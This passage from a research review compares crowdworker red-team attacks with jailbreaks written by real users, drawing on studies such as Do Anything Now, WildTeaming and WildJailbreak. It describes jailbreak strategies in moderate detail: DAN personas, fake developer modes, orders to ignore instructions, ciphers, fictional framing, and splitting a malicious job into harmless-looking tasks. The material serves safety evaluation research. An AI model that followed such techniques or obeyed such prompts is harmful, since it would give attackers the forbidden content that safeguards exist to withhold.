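The deployment also directly tested whether training on crowdworkers' attacks prepares a filter for the public. BlenderBot 3's safety classifier had been trained on several older datasets, including Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. It scored 80 out of 100 on that dataset but only 51 on messages from the deployment, by the measure Facebook's researchers had used for their 2020 filter. When the researchers added labelled deployment data to its training, its score on deployment messages rose to 98 and its score on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue stayed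 at 80. They concluded that the public and crowdworkers can write very differently.

That conclusion is plausible, but the gap exaggerates the difference. The old classifier screened the bot's replies during the deployment, so it had missed every unsafe reply that reached a user. The test therefore included cases that the classifier was certain to fail. A fair test would have used unfiltered conversations or filtered the crowdworkers' conversations in the same way.

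### Jailbreaks that people share

Logs show how often people use a jailbreak but rarely where it came from. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, instead collected prompts from where people post them. From December 2022 to December 2023, they gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. Users or the researchers had labelled 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks, and the labels proved reliable in a manual check of 400 prompts.

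They then grouped similar jailbreaks together, based on how many characters would have to change to turn one into another. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which they call "communities". About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. A typical small group appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger groups on average appeared in seven sources, came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people share and modify the prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear.

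The oldest large group of jailbreak prompts is DAN and its close variants, which give the chatbot a new character and repeat that this character has no rules. A more advanced group adds a fake developer mode, orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims about changes since the chatbot's training, and a demand that it always answer. Other groups ask for two replies from characters with opposite values, set the request in a fictional world, or claim that the conversation is an exception to the usual rules. Many prompts combine several of these techniques. Jailbreak prompts also resemble ordinary role-play prompts so closely that a filter based on meaning would struggle to tell them apart.

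Most of the jailbreaks are long, with an average of 555 tokens (words or pieces of words). Zheng and colleagues calculated that users' messages averaged 19 tokens in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which crowdworkers wrote, and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The Anthropic figure includes ordinary requests as well as attacks, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. A shared jailbreak is usually a reusable template into which anyone can insert a request. Someone who expects to use a text repeatedly, or wants strangers to admire it, has more reason to polish it than a worker with five conversations to complete.

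Even so, a few people did most of the refining. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and averaged nine prompts each. The most active user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

New jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites that collect prompts about 23 days later. But from September 2023, those websites became the main source and supplied about three-quarters of new jailbreaks. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and some Discord users explicitly asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. Researchers who study only public forums will therefore see some jailbreaks months late and miss others entirely.

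This collection is better evidence of which strategies adversarial users try than of how common each one is. It lists many strategies that real people devised, and a developer can check whether a paid attack set includes them. But it counts distinct texts rather than uses, so a group with forty variants isn't necessarily more popular than a single prompt that thousands of people have pasted. It also omits the many people who post nothing. WildChat gives usage counts, but only for prompts that the researchers already recognised.

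### The people who invent them

The text of an attack doesn't show how someone came up with it, so Inie and colleagues interviewed the inventors. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each interviewee to suggest others. After the first interview, they also asked for demonstrations, so many participants attacked a model live while explaining what they were doing. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. They stopped at 28 interviews because new ones were adding little.

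The 12 strategies and 35 techniques they identified fall into five families.

| Family | Strategies | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising | Writes the request in code or a cipher, adds text that looks like an official instruction, or changes the tone |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Distracts the model, starts with a small request and builds up, or asks innocent-sounding questions that bring out prejudice |
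| Possible worlds | Emulation; world building | Has the model imitate a computer, or describes a world with different rules |
| Fictionalising | Switching genres; re-storying; role play | Asks for a poem or forum post, redirects a story, or assigns a character |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Generates new replies until one works, or asks the model itself for ideas |

The interviews don't show how common each strategy was. Inie and colleagues chose not to count, because they wanted to map what people do and considered unusual methods as interesting as popular ones.

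Interviewees described planning little. One compared the activity to "hacking at something with a machete", and several talked about magic or alchemy, because they often couldn't explain why a prompt worked. Most kept no organised record of their attempts. Inie and colleagues call the activity limit-seeking, since the aim was to find out what the model would do against its creators' wishes. The hobbyists are a little like crowdworkers in that a strange or funny reply could satisfy them even if it wasn't the one they had wanted.

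Interviewees learned more from each other than crowdworkers did. They borrowed and modified prompts, and were careful to credit whoever had thought of them first. One described perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter who built on each other's ideas as in improvised comedy. Even members of professional red teams took methods from Twitter. In Anthropic's 2022 study, by contrast, hundreds of workers completed their tasks separately. If good jailbreaks depend on many people improving the same idea, adding more isolated workers may not produce them.

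Inie and colleagues also describe the activity as non-malicious, but this is partly a matter of definition, because they classed it as red teaming, which they say is always non-malicious. The people they studied shared their methods openly, so the sample was very unlikely to include criminals.

The sample has other gaps. Only four of the twelve practitioners approached who weren't men agreed to take part. Many interviewees worked in software or research, at companies such as Microsoft and Google, but one managed inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews also reveal little about people who only paste in prompts written by others. WildChat suggests that these people far outnumber those who write their own, and that they account for much of the actual use.

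### Malicious users

Criminals may well appear in the public logs, but nothing identifies them. AI companies know more because they can see whole accounts. Anthropic's reports on malware, espionage, fraud and political influence cover only people the company caught, so they probably underrepresent those who disguise their work well.

It is unclear how many of the people in these reports needed a jailbreak, because much of what a criminal wants also has honest uses. Security testers need programs that look for weaknesses in a network, and salespeople need persuasive emails. The wording of a criminal's request for such things may break no rule, even though the purpose does.

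Chatbots have also answered many forbidden questions without a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues put 390 questions that broke OpenAI's usage policy to six models from 2023. Five of the six answered between 41% and 60% of them, and the sixth, which had almost no protection, answered 86%. The questions ranged from legal and financial advice to malware, and the models refused the plainly criminal ones much more often. On GPT-3.5, jailbreaks raised the share of questions answered from 41% to 69% on average, and the best one raised it to almost 100%. Today's chatbots have different safeguards, so these rates no longer apply, but a direct question is still the easiest thing for an attacker to try first.

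When a direct request fails, a malicious user can hide its purpose. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and claimed to be carrying out legitimate security tests. An attack like this may not contain a single reply that a reviewer would call harmful, in which case the moderation tools that researchers use on chat logs would not flag it. Crowdworkers who rate one conversation at a time would have no reason to produce such an attack.

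The populations differ in their goals and in how long they keep trying. The evidence is much stronger for some of the entries below than for others.

| Population | Aim | Persistence | Sharing | Typical strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who provoke or abuse a bot | Amusement, sexual talk, venting anger | Often a full conversation | Little evidence of any | Insults, sexual remarks, requests for offensive opinions |
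| People who want forbidden content for themselves | The content, very often erotica | Some return to the same prompt many times | Many copy prompts that others have posted | Direct requests, copied role-play prompts |
| Hobbyists who invent jailbreaks | Curiosity, fun, concern about AI | Minutes to an afternoon per attack; a few refine prompts for months | Mostly open, sometimes in closed groups | Role play, fiction, encoding, gradual escalation |
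| Malicious users | Malware, fraud, espionage, political influence | Poorly documented, but the aim gives them reason to continue | Mostly hidden | Requests that look like legitimate work, large jobs split into small tasks |

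## Comparing the variety of strategies in paid and real attacks

Researchers have usually studied crowdworkers' attacks and real users' jailbreaks separately, with different labels. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, labelled both the same way and counted the strategies. They found 5,688 distinct strategies in prompts from chat logs and 66 in a sample of Anthropic's paid attacks. They concluded that public data for safety training is not adversarial enough. Much of the 86-fold gap comes from sample size, and how they chose the prompts may explain a good part of the rest.

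### How WildTeaming extracts strategies

Jiang and colleagues took conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which the user sent only one message, and kept those where OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the message or the reply. They then gave each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and dropped the prompt if the safety classifier Llama Guard classified the answer as harmless. They wanted to remove trivial requests that even this model would refuse. This left 16,854 prompts.

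The researchers read about 200 of these and listed and defined 35 seed strategies. Some are familiar jailbreak methods, such as giving the model an evil character or replacing harmful words with code words. Others are much milder, such as asking politely or requesting a particular writing style.

GPT-4 did the rest of the labelling. It first reduced each prompt to the plain request behind it, then compared the two and listed every strategy that turned the request into the prompt. It could pick from the seed list or define a new strategy, and it had to quote the passage where each one appeared. The strategies it added include attaching a content warning to the harmful text, presenting the request as part of the user's job and claiming that the people affected had consented.

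GPT-4 often described the same strategy in different words, so the researchers converted each of its definitions into a numerical representation of its meaning and grouped the definitions that were similar enough. Each group, called a cluster, counts as one strategy. A "mention" is one strategy identified in one prompt, so a prompt that combines role play with code words contributes two mentions.

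They also labelled prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected from online communities, and attacks generated by PAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it.

| Source | Prompts | Mentions | Mentions per prompt | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 8,981 | 62,218 | 6.93 | 3,903 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 43,220 | 5.49 | 2,526 |
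| Both logs combined | 16,854 | 105,438 | 6.26 | 5,688 |
| Jailbreaks posted online | 666 | 4,378 | 6.57 | 510 |
| PAIR | 400 | 1,854 | 4.64 | 162 |
| Anthropic's paid attacks | 500 | 884 | 1.77 | 66 |

Two other public datasets for safety training gave figures close to Anthropic's, with 1.82 and 2.07 mentions per prompt.

### The gap at equal sample size

The logs contained 119 times as many mentions as the paid attacks. Any large collection will contain more rare strategies than a small one, even if the same people wrote both. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of insect species in two forests after catching far more insects in one. They solve it by drawing many random samples the size of the smaller catch from the larger one and counting the species in each.

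Anyone with the labelled mentions could do the same here, by repeatedly drawing 884 at random and counting the clusters. Jiang and colleagues report only totals, so the following is a rough calculation from their totals and not a result of theirs. It uses a formula that describes how the number of distinct words grows with the length of a text:

*V = K n^b*

Here *V* is the number of clusters, *n* is the number of mentions, and *K* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. If *b* were 1, new clusters would keep appearing at a constant rate per mention. The lower *b* is, the more often later mentions repeat earlier strategies.

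Two points are enough to estimate *b*. Adding LMSYS-Chat-1M to WildChat multiplies the mentions by 1.69 and the clusters by 1.46, which gives a *b* of about 0.71. On that curve, 884 mentions from the logs would contain about 187 clusters. Starting from LMSYS-Chat-1M instead gives a *b* of about 0.91 and 73 clusters. The paid attacks had 66 clusters, so the logs would have between 1.1 and 2.8 times as many, rather than 86 times.

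These estimates are shaky because the second log adds different users and models as well as more mentions, and because they extrapolate a long way, from 105,438 mentions down to 884. The posted jailbreaks provide a check with less extrapolation, since they contain only 4,378 mentions. With the same two values of *b*, 884 mentions from that collection would contain between 119 and 163 clusters, or 1.8 to 2.5 times the paid figure.

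The paper's two lists of its most common strategies allow another check, but they are inconsistent. In one, the top 15 strategies account for 77% of occurrences. If that means 77% of all mentions, about 680 of every 884 mentions would belong to those 15 strategies. The other 200 or so could add at most 200 clusters, for a maximum of about 215. In the other list, the 20 largest clusters account for only 26%, and no other cluster can exceed about 0.3%. At those shares, 884 mentions would contain between about 250 and 630 clusters, roughly 4 to 10 times the number in the paid attacks. The two lists can't both give shares of all mentions. The second may leave out the seed strategies, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

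So the gap in variety is probably small at an equal number of mentions, and even on the least favourable reading it is about a tenth of the published gap. But a developer pays for attacks, so the comparison should also be made at an equal number of attacks. Real prompts contain more strategies each, so 500 of them would supply about 3,100 mentions. Based on the two curves, those mentions would contain between 230 and 460 clusters, which is 3.5 to 7 times as many as in the 500 paid attacks. The posted jailbreaks again fall within the range, at around 400 clusters per 500 prompts, and this estimate is fairly reliable because it only scales down from 666 prompts. Most of the remaining gap therefore depends on whether real attacks combine three or four times as many strategies as paid ones.

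### Why real prompts contain more strategies

The researchers filtered the logs before counting, but the paper doesn't mention filtering the paid attacks. If they didn't, they compared a selected group of real prompts with an ordinary sample of paid ones.

The filter keeps elaborate prompts much more often than plain ones. Jiang and colleagues tested a model trained on the same data as Tulu2-7B. It gave harmful answers to 21% of plain harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and to 50% of requests placed inside posted jailbreaks. A filter that keeps only prompts that draw a harmful answer would therefore remove most plain requests and keep about half of the jailbreaks. The paid attacks contain many plain requests, which bring down the average.

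This could account for a large part of the gap. Of the 54,427 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with a flagged message, only 7,873, or about 14%, supplied a prompt for the final count. If the discarded conversations averaged one strategy each, the average for all flagged conversations would be about 1.65, slightly below the 1.77 in the paid attacks.

The assumed value is invented and probably too low. The researchers also discarded every conversation with more than one user message, some of which must have contained elaborate attacks, and the small model will have refused some clever jailbreaks. But the calculation shows that the filter alone could produce a gap of the observed size, so the published averages can't establish that real users combine more strategies than crowdworkers.

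The posted jailbreaks reached a high average without this filter, but people had already selected them. Someone chose to post each one, presumably because it worked or looked clever, and Shen and colleagues then kept those labelled as jailbreaks. A fair comparison would use the few paid attacks that crowdworkers thought worth sharing.

#### What counts as a strategy

The labelling instructions also raise the number of strategies counted in long prompts. The researchers told GPT-4 that the prompt was a jailbroken version of the plain request, and asked it to be exhaustive. GPT-4 can therefore label a request for a long erotic story with plenty of dialogue as using irrelevant instructions and style constraints, although the user may simply want that kind of story.

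Length alone might explain much of the difference, because a labeller who marks every strategy has more to find in a longer text. Users' messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M are on average nearly four times as long as those in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, while the real attacks contain about three times as many strategies per prompt as the paid ones.

The seed list came entirely from the logs, which gives the logs a further advantage in this comparison, because GPT-4 had ready-made labels for what real users did but had to create a new label for anything that only crowdworkers did. The many sexual prompts in the logs also affected which strategies were identified. Two of the 35 seeds are role play as a sexual character and role play as an evil bot, and one of the larger clusters of GPT-4's labels is about assigning sexual characters. Crowdworkers rarely asked for erotica, so they had little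 reason to use such strategies.

#### Conversations, targets and dates

All the logged prompts come from conversations with a single user message, so they exclude attackers who build up to a forbidden request over several messages, however common that method is. Anthropic's workers usually had up to four turns, and some probably spread one attack across them. If the researchers labelled only one message from each paid conversation, as the word "queries" suggests, they missed any tactic that depended on the other messages. Using single messages therefore leaves out gradual attacks on both sides, and it isn't clear which side loses more.

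Most of the paid attacks also targeted weakly protected models, while WildChat's users faced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which refused much more often. Among the real-user logs, WildChat has 6.93 strategies per prompt, compared with 5.49 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where users could choose unprotected models. This is consistent with refusals leading people to write more elaborate prompts, but WildChat's users also copied many popular jailbreaks, and each copy adds several strategy mentions to the total.

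How much an attacker could copy from others depended on the date. Anthropic's workers probably had few public jailbreaks to copy, whereas a user in 2023 could paste in a text that combined eight strategies without having thought of any of them. The logs may therefore be evidence of how many strategies people use, but much weaker evidence of how many they could invent.

Later attacks on better-protected models differ again. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Nineteen of them use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer. The researchers chose the 28 to cover a broad range of realistic techniques, so 19 in 28 isn't an estimate of how often attackers use ciphers. But WildTeaming would probably have missed nearly all of those 19,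 because a moderation tool is unlikely to flag enciphered text and a small model like Tulu2-7B would probably fail to decode the request. Developers are now most worried about attacks that work on strong models, and WildTeaming's filter can miss these because it selects attacks that work on weak ones.

These problems probably don't explain the whole gap. Real users could copy public jailbreaks, had reasons to reuse them, and faced chatbots that refused more often, all of which should produce denser prompts. The direction of Jiang and colleagues' finding is therefore plausible, but the factor of 3.5 is probably too high.

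### The number of strategies is not coverage

Even a perfect count of strategies would not show how many real attacks the paid set covers. Crowdworkers' 66 clusters could account for most real attacks if they are the most common ones in the logs, or for very few if most are rare in the logs or absent from them. The published totals don't show how many of the 66 also occur in the logs.

A paid set containing only the 15 most common strategies would cover 77% of mentions on the first list of common strategies, while one with the 20 largest clusters on the second list would cover 26%, despite having more strategies.

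Coverage is also harder to define when attacks combine several strategies. If each real prompt uses six strategies, a paid set that covers 77% of mentions would contain at least one strategy from almost every real prompt. But if strategies combined at random, it would contain all six for only about a fifth of those prompts. Training a model to recognise role play may or may not prepare it for role play combined with code words, a fake system message and three other strategies.

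The clusters are very fine. One of the largest twenty involves making the harmful act seem small, and another places the request in a relationship between a mentor and a pupil. Other clusters combine different things, such as one about characters who break rules that also includes threats to the model's existence. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) clustered WildTeaming strategies that an automated attacker had used successfully against Llama-3-70B. It required at least 15 examples per cluster and found nine families, including fictitious framing, role play and obfuscation. Much of the drop from thousands to nine must be due to coarser clustering, though some of it is because the paper used only a selection of the original strategies.

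At this coarser level, researchers tend to agree. Inie and colleagues compared their 12 strategies with lists published after their interviews and found that the great majority of the categories overlapped. A few hundred varied paid attacks might well include all nine families or all 12 strategies, but not thousands of clusters, because 500 prompts with fewer than two strategies each contain fewer than 1,000 strategies in total.

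Even two sets of real attacks would fail a test of coverage at the finest level. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M have a total of 6,429 clusters when counted separately and 5,688 when combined. If the researchers grouped all the definitions together, only 741 clusters occur in both sets, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains just 19% of WildChat's clusters, although volunteers wrote both sets on free websites in the same period. A paid set that contained a fifth of a log's clusters would therefore match that log about as well as another log did, even though a fifth seems low on its own.

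### Training on the mined strategies

Jiang and colleagues also turned the strategies into training data. They had GPT-4 write about 50,000 plain harmful requests, then had GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, rewrite them using two to seven strategies chosen at random from the logs. After removing rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless, they had 82,728 disguised harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They added about 50,000 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones and 78,706 harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The whole dataset, called WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 examples.

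They then trained several copies of a small model, Llama 2 7B, on general data plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The figures below, from *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, are the percentages of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. One comparison model was trained on older public safety data, including the Anthropic set.

| Safety data added | Plain requests from HarmBench | Posted jailbreaks | Disguised requests from WildJailbreak |
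|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Older public datasets | 66.0 | 27.3 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreak: plain requests only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 |
| WildJailbreak: disguised harmful requests only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 |
| WildJailbreak: disguised requests, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 |
| All of WildJailbreak | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 |

Poor attacks are only one possible reason the older datasets performed badly. The datasets were designed to teach a model which of two replies is better, but the researchers trained the model to reproduce the better one. Many of the preferred replies that Chehbouni and colleagues audited were harmful, which could explain why the model became slightly worse at refusing plain requests. The older data also included posted jailbreaks, so its better result on those is weak evidence about crowdworkers' attacks.

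Comparing different parts of WildJailbreak avoids most of these problems. Training on plain requests almost eliminated failures on plain requests but left the model vulnerable to more than half of the disguised ones. A model trained on a paid set of mostly direct requests could easily have the same weakness.

Strategies taken from real users were not enough by themselves either. Training on disguised harmful requests alone reduced failures on other disguised requests from WildJailbreak to 1%. Posted jailbreaks still succeeded 44% of the time, about as often as after training on plain requests. That rate fell to 16% only when the researchers added harmless requests written in the same disguised style. The scores on WildJailbreak's own test are therefore near-perfect partly because its attacks were made in the same way as the training data. The posted jailbreaks are a better test because people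 wrote them.

This method let the researchers correct some faults in the logs. They generated harmful requests on many subjects, so erotica doesn't dominate the training data as it does the logs. But choosing strategies at random loses whatever the logs showed about how often people use and combine them, so a failure rate measured on WildJailbreak doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use.

Other researchers still use it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) includes 2,000 of its disguised harmful requests, which average 142 tokens, compared with 18 for HarmBench's direct ones. Language models wrote the disguised requests, so their length isn't evidence of how long real attacks are.

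### What a clean result can prove

A difference between paid and real attacks matters most when a developer uses the paid ones to argue that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong that argument can be. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that fails 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 attempts in a test, so a test with no failures is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance, so the same result is only weak evidence against that rate.

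Kaur compares two possible failure rates by dividing the chance of seeing no failures under one by the chance under the other. If 520 attempts produce no failures, the odds shift in favour of a 0.5% failure rate over 1% by a factor of nearly 14, but in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare and catastrophic ones.

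The calculation requires independent attempts, but attacks by the same person usually resemble each other. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a group of related attempts and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. The Anthropic dataset has 38,961 attacks by 324 workers, or about 120 each. If ρ were 0.1, a value Kaur uses as an example, those attacks would carry about as much information as 3,000 independent ones. Nobody has published the real value for that dataset. When an attacker changes each prompt in response to the last refusal, Kaur would count the whole series as one attempt.

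The calculation also requires the tested attacks to represent those the model will face. Kaur shows that if they don't, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on failures in use, no matter how many attempts it includes.

Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M to see how well they match real use. On measures of similarity in wording and meaning, prompts within the benchmarks averaged 0.18 and 0.19, while benchmark prompts and user queries averaged only 0.057 and 0.055. On a separate set of distance measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020), so a developer can't assume that testing on both covers real use.

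The distances don't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur warns that the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, and that a good set of attacks should look different from ordinary questions. A benchmark could be far from these queries and still very close to what attackers write. Checking that would require a large collection of real adversarial traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public. The paper argues that building such a collection matters more than making benchmarks bigger.

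The 16,854 prompts from WildTeaming are probably the nearest substitute, since anyone can reconstruct a similar set from the public logs. But they all date from before mid-2024, come from two free websites and were filtered to remove failed attacks. Kaur's comparison includes no crowdworker data either, so it can't answer the question about paid attacks.

### Other comparisons, and one that would settle the question

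*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) comes closest to a second direct comparison. It combines 2.2 million records, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and data from two public red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference. Participants in those events were invited to attack models, so they are more like crowdworkers than the LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat users are, though they came from a community of hackers.

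Creo and colleagues measured the complexity of messages by their length, variety of vocabulary, predictability and similar properties. They found almost no difference between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations, and 94% of the comparisons between datasets showed small or negligible differences. The largest differences were between the two DEF CON events, which drew on the same community. This suggests that the way an event is organised can make two sets of attacks differ considerably, even when similar people take part.

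We can learn little about strategies from the study, though. The researchers identified jailbreaks by automatic toxicity scores, which have much the same weaknesses as the moderation flags that Zheng and colleagues used. They also read a sample of conversations from DEF CON and ShareGPT (where ChatGPT users share their conversations) and found that most weren't jailbreak attempts. Even with better labels, length and vocabulary might not distinguish an attack that uses role play from one that uses false authority.

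Strategy frequencies are also hard to compare across papers. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, 51% of the students' attacks used impersonation or a fictional scenario. WildTeaming lists fictitious scenarios as 15.5% of occurrences. If this is a share of mentions, fiction could appear in nearly every logged prompt, because each prompt has about six mentions. If it is a share of prompts, fiction is much rarer in the logs than in the students' attacks. The comparison is further complicated because the students faced a different model and had a different list of strategies.

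A decisive study would need paid crowdworkers and real adversarial users to attack the same chatbot in the same weeks. An AI company is best placed to run it, and could keep the conversations private and publish only the counts of each strategy.

The company would draw an even sample of conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, rather than choosing them with a moderation tool, and have people identify the attacks in it. It would have to include failed attempts, polite ones and long conversations. It would then pay crowdworkers to attack the same chatbot and keep every attempt. Finding enough real attacks would take a lot of reading, since most conversations are innocent. The company could use automatic tools to find likely attacks as long as it also checked a random sample of the remaining conversations to estimate how many attacks the tools had missed.

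Next, the analysts would mix the paid and real conversations and hide where each came from. Labellers would use a list of strategies drawn equally from both sets, with narrower techniques grouped into broad families. They would label whole conversations and mark copied prompts. The analysts could then compare equal numbers of attackers, not just equal numbers of attacks, because one prolific person can otherwise dominate the results.

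With those labels, the company could measure coverage and proportionality directly. It could also replay both sets several times on the same model to see whether paid and real attacks with the same strategy succeed equally often. To interpret the results, it would need to measure how well one random half of the real attackers covers the other, since no paid set could reasonably be expected to do better.

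The required sample size depends on how rare a strategy one wants to find. If crowdworkers use a strategy in 1% of their attacks, 299 independent attacks give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A strategy they use in 0.1% of their attacks requires 2,995 for the same chance.

Researchers could run a cheaper version with data that is already public. They could put the opening messages of all 38,961 Anthropic attacks through the filter that Jiang and colleagues used on the logs, then give a labeller equal numbers of prompts from each source without saying which was which. They could also have a sample of unfiltered prompts from each source labelled. The chatbots and dates would still differ, but the results would show how much of the gap in strategies per prompt comes from the filter.

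## How recruitment, pay and instructions shape the attacks

Researchers who pay for attacks decide who can take part, what earns money and what the rules are. Each decision affects what the workers write, and these decisions probably cause some of the differences between paid workers' attacks and those of real adversarial users.

### Who takes the job

Ganguli and colleagues asked their 324 workers to fill in a short demographic survey, and 115 did. None of the 115 was aged 18 to 24, and almost three-quarters were 35 or older. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. If the respondents were typical of the workforce, people aged 18 to 24 probably made up less than 3% of it. If their share were 3%, there would be only a 3% chance of finding none among 115 people.

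Age could matter because people write attacks from what they know. A 20-year-old is more likely to know the slang, games and internet characters that appear in many jailbreaks, and may spend more time where people share jailbreaks. This is a guess, because the public chat logs don't record users' ages. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether age or education affected the attacks either, because they had collected the data anonymously and couldn't match the survey answers to what each person wrote.

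*STAR*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether attackers succeed more often when they belong to the group they target. Researchers asked people to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, and aimed for members of that group to write half of the attacks. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and non-members in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test didn't compare strategies, and it covered race and gender but not age or education.

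### What pay per task rewards

Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack, whether or not the attack worked. The researchers found that workers could complete at least two sets an hour, or one attack every six minutes, which brought their pay to at least California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. A worker who took three minutes per attack would have earned twice as much per hour as one who took six. Most of the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed spent at least fifteen minutes on an attack. A worker who did the same would have earned no more than $7.60 an hour, about half the minimum wage.

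Anthropic's companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), acknowledges that the pay structure on Mechanical Turk "incentivized quicker conversations". Some workers went faster still by writing a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, beginning with a given letter, and then repeatedly changing the group and the letter. With ten groups and twenty letters, one template would produce 200 attacks, worth at least $300.

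The pay also encouraged a few people to do most of the work. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. This greatly reduces how much can be learned from the dataset about attackers in general. The earlier illustration of Kaur's correction assumed that every worker wrote the same number of attacks, which made the dataset equivalent to about 3,000 independent attacks. Using the actual distribution lowers that figure to below 800.

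Ganguli and colleagues repeated their main analysis with adjustments for prolific workers and for differences in skill, and the chatbots' safety ranking held up. This supports using the results to compare those chatbots, but it doesn't show that 50 prolific workers tried the range of strategies that thousands of users would.

Real users also repeat themselves, but the WildChat users who kept sending the same erotic prompt presumably did so because it worked and they wanted another story. A crowdworker can make money by repeating a template even if it fails every time. Someone who needs one particular answer, by contrast, gains nothing from a second easy success on another subject, but may find hours of failed attempts worthwhile if the last one works.

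### How the rules narrow the attacks

Anthropic's workers usually covered five different topics in a set of five conversations, which made the data more varied. The rules against obvious profanity and against changing topic within a conversation made the attacks easier to label, but real users often swear at chatbots, and some jailbreakers change the subject to distract the model.

The researchers also suggested four turns per conversation. Workers could continue past four but earned no extra money for it, so an attack that needed ten messages was badly paid. Workers also had to write a plan beforehand, which left less room for the improvising that hobbyists rely on.

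After interviewing content moderation professionals, the researchers made it a rule that workers stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. Dropping this rule would be hard to justify, since it would mean pressuring people to write about child abuse or suicide. But people who want such material from a chatbot aren't reluctant to ask for it, so the rule removes the attacks that some real users are most determined to make.

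Nobody has measured how much each rule changed the Anthropic attacks. The closest experiment, by Feffer and colleagues, used AI attackers. They took five sets of instructions from human exercises and wrote nine versions of each, one for each combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 versions. The researchers then refined the attacks with PAIR and tried them on five target models.

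Naming a different kind of harm in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as switching the target model (1.31). More detailed instructions could make attacks less successful. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, 14% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only physical harm in general, but only about 5% succeeded when they specified loss of life, probably because the more explicit requests triggered refusals.

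Attacks based on instructions with worked examples succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 14% for instructions without them. Attacks based on instructions that explicitly defined harm succeeded less often, at 15% compared with 19% for instructions that didn't. These two results are weaker evidence because the sets of instructions with examples or definitions also differed from the others in other ways. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to people, who may ignore wording that a language model follows closely.

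### Other ways to pay

The main alternatives to flat pay per task are points, bonuses, hourly pay and prizes. Each gives attackers a different way to do well.

| Scheme | What the attacker gains by | What brings no extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay per task | Finishing more tasks | A harder or more original attack |
| Points without cash value | Doing whatever the game scores | Anything the game doesn't score |
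| Bonus for each verified success | Finding more successes, starting with the easiest | A promising attempt that fails |
| Hourly pay | Working for longer | A better attack, or a faster one |
| Prizes | Beating others on the organisers' chosen measures | Good attacks that miss the prize places |

#### Points and bonuses

Some researchers who collected attacks in rounds used points, but there is little evidence of what points do by themselves. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki, 2017) mentions a 2005 game in which volunteers reworded sentences and scored points for matching an existing version. Duplicates made up 29% of the volunteers' sentences, compared with 1% to 13% in the paper's own experiments with paid workers. The points may well have worked as intended, since they rewarded matches.

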